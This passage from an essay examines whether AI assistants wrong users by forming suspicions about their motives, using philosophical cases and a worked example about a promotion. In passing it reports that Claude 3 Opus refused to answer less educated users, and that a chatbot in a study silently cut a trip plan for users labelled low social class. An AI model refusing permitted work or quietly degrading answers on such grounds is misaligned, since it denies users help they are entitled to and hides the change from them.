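An assistant might owe someone a better opinion even if its low opinion does them no harm. Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder describe a recovering alcoholic, eight months sober, who gets through a reception without drinking. A guest spills wine on his sleeve. When he comes home, his wife smells it, and he can see from her face that she thinks he has started drinking again. Basu and Schroeder argue that her belief wrongs him, apart from anything she says or does.

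A common objection is that beliefs should follow the evidence, and the smell of wine is evidence. If she went too far, it was by becoming certain before she asked. A language model also may not have beliefs in the sense that matters here. But if an assistant stores the note "User has probably relapsed" and uses it for months, the user has a fair complaint against the company whether or not the model believes anything.

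A stronger reply is that other people may be owed the truth about a suspect's motives. Suppose a charity's trustee asks an assistant to review the director's proposal to hire a building firm, and the papers show that the director's brother owns the firm. If the assistant leaves out the family connection to avoid thinking badly of the director, it fails the donors, whose money is at stake.

Some philosophers say that a belief needs more evidence when a mistake would wrong somebody. Here that applies to both suspicion and trust, because the trustee can wrong the director by suspecting him too readily and the donors by trusting him too long. The assistant can address this by separating the belief from the precaution. It can say that the connection is a conflict of interest but doesn't show favouritism, and that two more quotes would settle whether the price is fair. The trustees can get those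 quotes without believing anything bad about the director.

Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes a related wrong, in which a listener gives someone's word too little weight because of prejudice. In one of her examples, from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Ripley killed her fiancé, but the fiancé's father dismisses her by contrasting female intuition with facts. Claude 3 Opus did something similar when it declined to answer less educated users because a question seemed beyond them.

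Discounting someone's word isn't always unjust. Fricker objects to doing so out of prejudice, so her objection doesn't apply to a buyer who trusts a salesman less because of his commission. Believing one person too readily can also wrong another. An assistant that accepts everything a user says about their sister wrongs the sister, who will probably never hear about it. José Medina has argued that giving some speakers too much credibility is part of the injustice Fricker describes.

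### "What are my real reasons for wanting this promotion?"

Suppose a software engineer asks an assistant this question. Over the past month she has told it that the new job pays $15,000 more, that she would stop writing code and manage eight people, and that she wants to fix how her team plans its work. She has also mentioned twice that a friend from university now runs a department.

The assistant should talk about motives here because she asked it to. Lewis's objection doesn't apply, since her motives are the subject rather than a way of avoiding it. Strawson's doesn't apply either, because she is examining herself and wants help.

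The assistant should still be careful with the word "real", which assumes that the reasons she already knows about are fake. She may want both to fix the planning and to catch up with her friend. The assumption is an unsupported premise, and OpenAI's August 2026 update, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), clarified how models should handle such premises.

To find out how much each reason matters, the assistant could ask her to imagine being offered part of the promotion without the rest:

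| If she mainly wants | The pay rise in her current job | The title, with her current work and pay | The power to change the planning, with no title or pay rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Money** | Would satisfy her | Wouldn't | Wouldn't |
| **Recognition** | Might help a little | Would satisfy her | Wouldn't |
| **A better-run team** | Wouldn't | Wouldn't | Would satisfy her |

Her answers are only weak evidence, because people are often wrong about what they would do and like to give admirable answers. But they are better evidence than two remarks about a friend, and she can see how the assistant gets from them to a conclusion. A good reply might be:

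"You've given two good reasons, the money and the planning, and I see no cause to doubt them. You've also mentioned your friend's job twice. You may just be sharing news, or her promotion may have made you feel behind. Would you still want this job if nobody outside the company ever heard about it? I'd also think about the coding, because you'd be giving it up and haven't said how you feel about that."

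A cynical reply, such as "You want to beat your friend," might be true, but it presents one possibility as fact. It also leaves out the coding, which probably matters more to whether she will be happy in the job.

Now suppose she had written only, "Help me prepare for my promotion interview." The assistant has the same evidence, so its guess about the friend is just as likely to be right, but it should keep the guess to itself. Her reasons for wanting the job make almost no difference to how she should prepare, and bringing up the friend would show her that the assistant had been studying her while she thought it was helping. If she asks how to explain why she wants the job, it can help her make the case about planning, which is true and relevant.

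Her motives would matter if she asked for something that affected somebody else. Say she wants a memo telling her manager that Tom, who is up for the same job, is unreliable. Tom can't defend himself in this conversation, so the assistant should seriously consider that she may be exaggerating. Without accusing her of rivalry, it can ask what Tom did and when, put only those incidents in the memo, and suggest she mention that she is also a candidate. If Tom really has missed four deadlines, these steps will also make the memo stronger.

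### Which habits would help?

One proposal is that assistants should ask about a user's purpose before guessing at it. Asking is worthwhile when the answer would change the reply, as with a resignation letter that might be a bid for a raise. Otherwise it is a nuisance. OpenAI tells its models to avoid trivial clarifying questions and, where they can, to give an answer that works for any likely reading of the request. Asking also won't expose a liar, and someone who is self-deceived will sincerely give a wrong answer. It mainly prevents ordinary misunderstandings, which are probably far more common than lies or self-deception.

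An assistant can also keep several explanations in mind. Cheng and colleagues already prompt models for three accounts of a user, but all three can share the same mistake. An assistant that considers whether the engineer might be envious, insecure or attention-seeking has considered three versions of the same suspicion. At least one account should be mundane, for example that she mentioned her friend because they had lunch that week. The numbers models attach to these accounts also deserve little trust, since the conflicting stories about the engine repair were given with equal confidence.

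Applying one standard to all sides is the easiest of these habits to test. A developer can give a model the engineer's complaint about Tom, then the same complaint from Tom about her, and see whether the model is equally sceptical. The same test with politicians, newspapers and companies would have revealed a good deal about Grok. An even-handed assistant can still reach different verdicts about different people. For example, if only one of two advisers earns a commission, it will trust that one less.

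Lewis's rule is to answer an argument before discussing the person who made it. Robinson and colleagues' harness came close to automating this rule, but it lost most of the benefit of good advice. In conversation, an assistant loses very little by following the rule. Once it has dealt properly with what someone said, it often no longer needs a theory about why they said it.

### Letting users see their profile

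All of these habits depend on the assistant checking itself. Users could do some of the checking if they could see what it assumes about them. Chen and colleagues probed a Llama 2 model for its guesses about users' age and background, then built a dashboard that showed these guesses beside the chat and let people change them. The nineteen people who tried it liked seeing the guesses, felt more in control, and used the dashboard to find biased behaviour. When one participant asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives with the user's social class set to low, the chatbot planned eight days and didn't mention the change.

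That is a strong argument for dashboards, because nobody reading the eight-day plan alone would have known anything was missing. But motives are harder to display than age. A user knows whether they are 60, but the engineer can't be certain that she isn't envious, and she might delete a correct guess because it stings. A label like "seeking validation: 70%" would also annoy people, make a rough estimate look like a measurement, and perhaps change how they write to the assistant. Someone who did mean harm could use the display to learn how to look innocent.

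People in the EU have a right to see and correct personal data about them. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled in the case of Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant, that an examiner's comments on his exam script were his personal data, but that the right to correct data doesn't let candidates correct wrong answers afterwards. An assistant's profile of a user could work similarly. The user should be able to remove "wants to beat her friend", which is an interpretation, but not to change three hours of recorded screen time to one hour.

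OpenAI's latest guidance partly conflicts with this. As Mowshowitz summarises it, a model should use what it knows about someone without overgeneralising, and where possible should work it in silently or naturally. That is fine for a fact such as the user being vegetarian, which doesn't need mentioning with every recipe. But it is a bad way to use a guess about motives, because the user has no chance to correct it.

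Developers could avoid much of the trouble by not storing guesses about motives. After talking to the engineer, an assistant needs to remember that her interview is on Thursday and that she wants to talk about planning. If she wants to discuss her friend again, she can bring it up.
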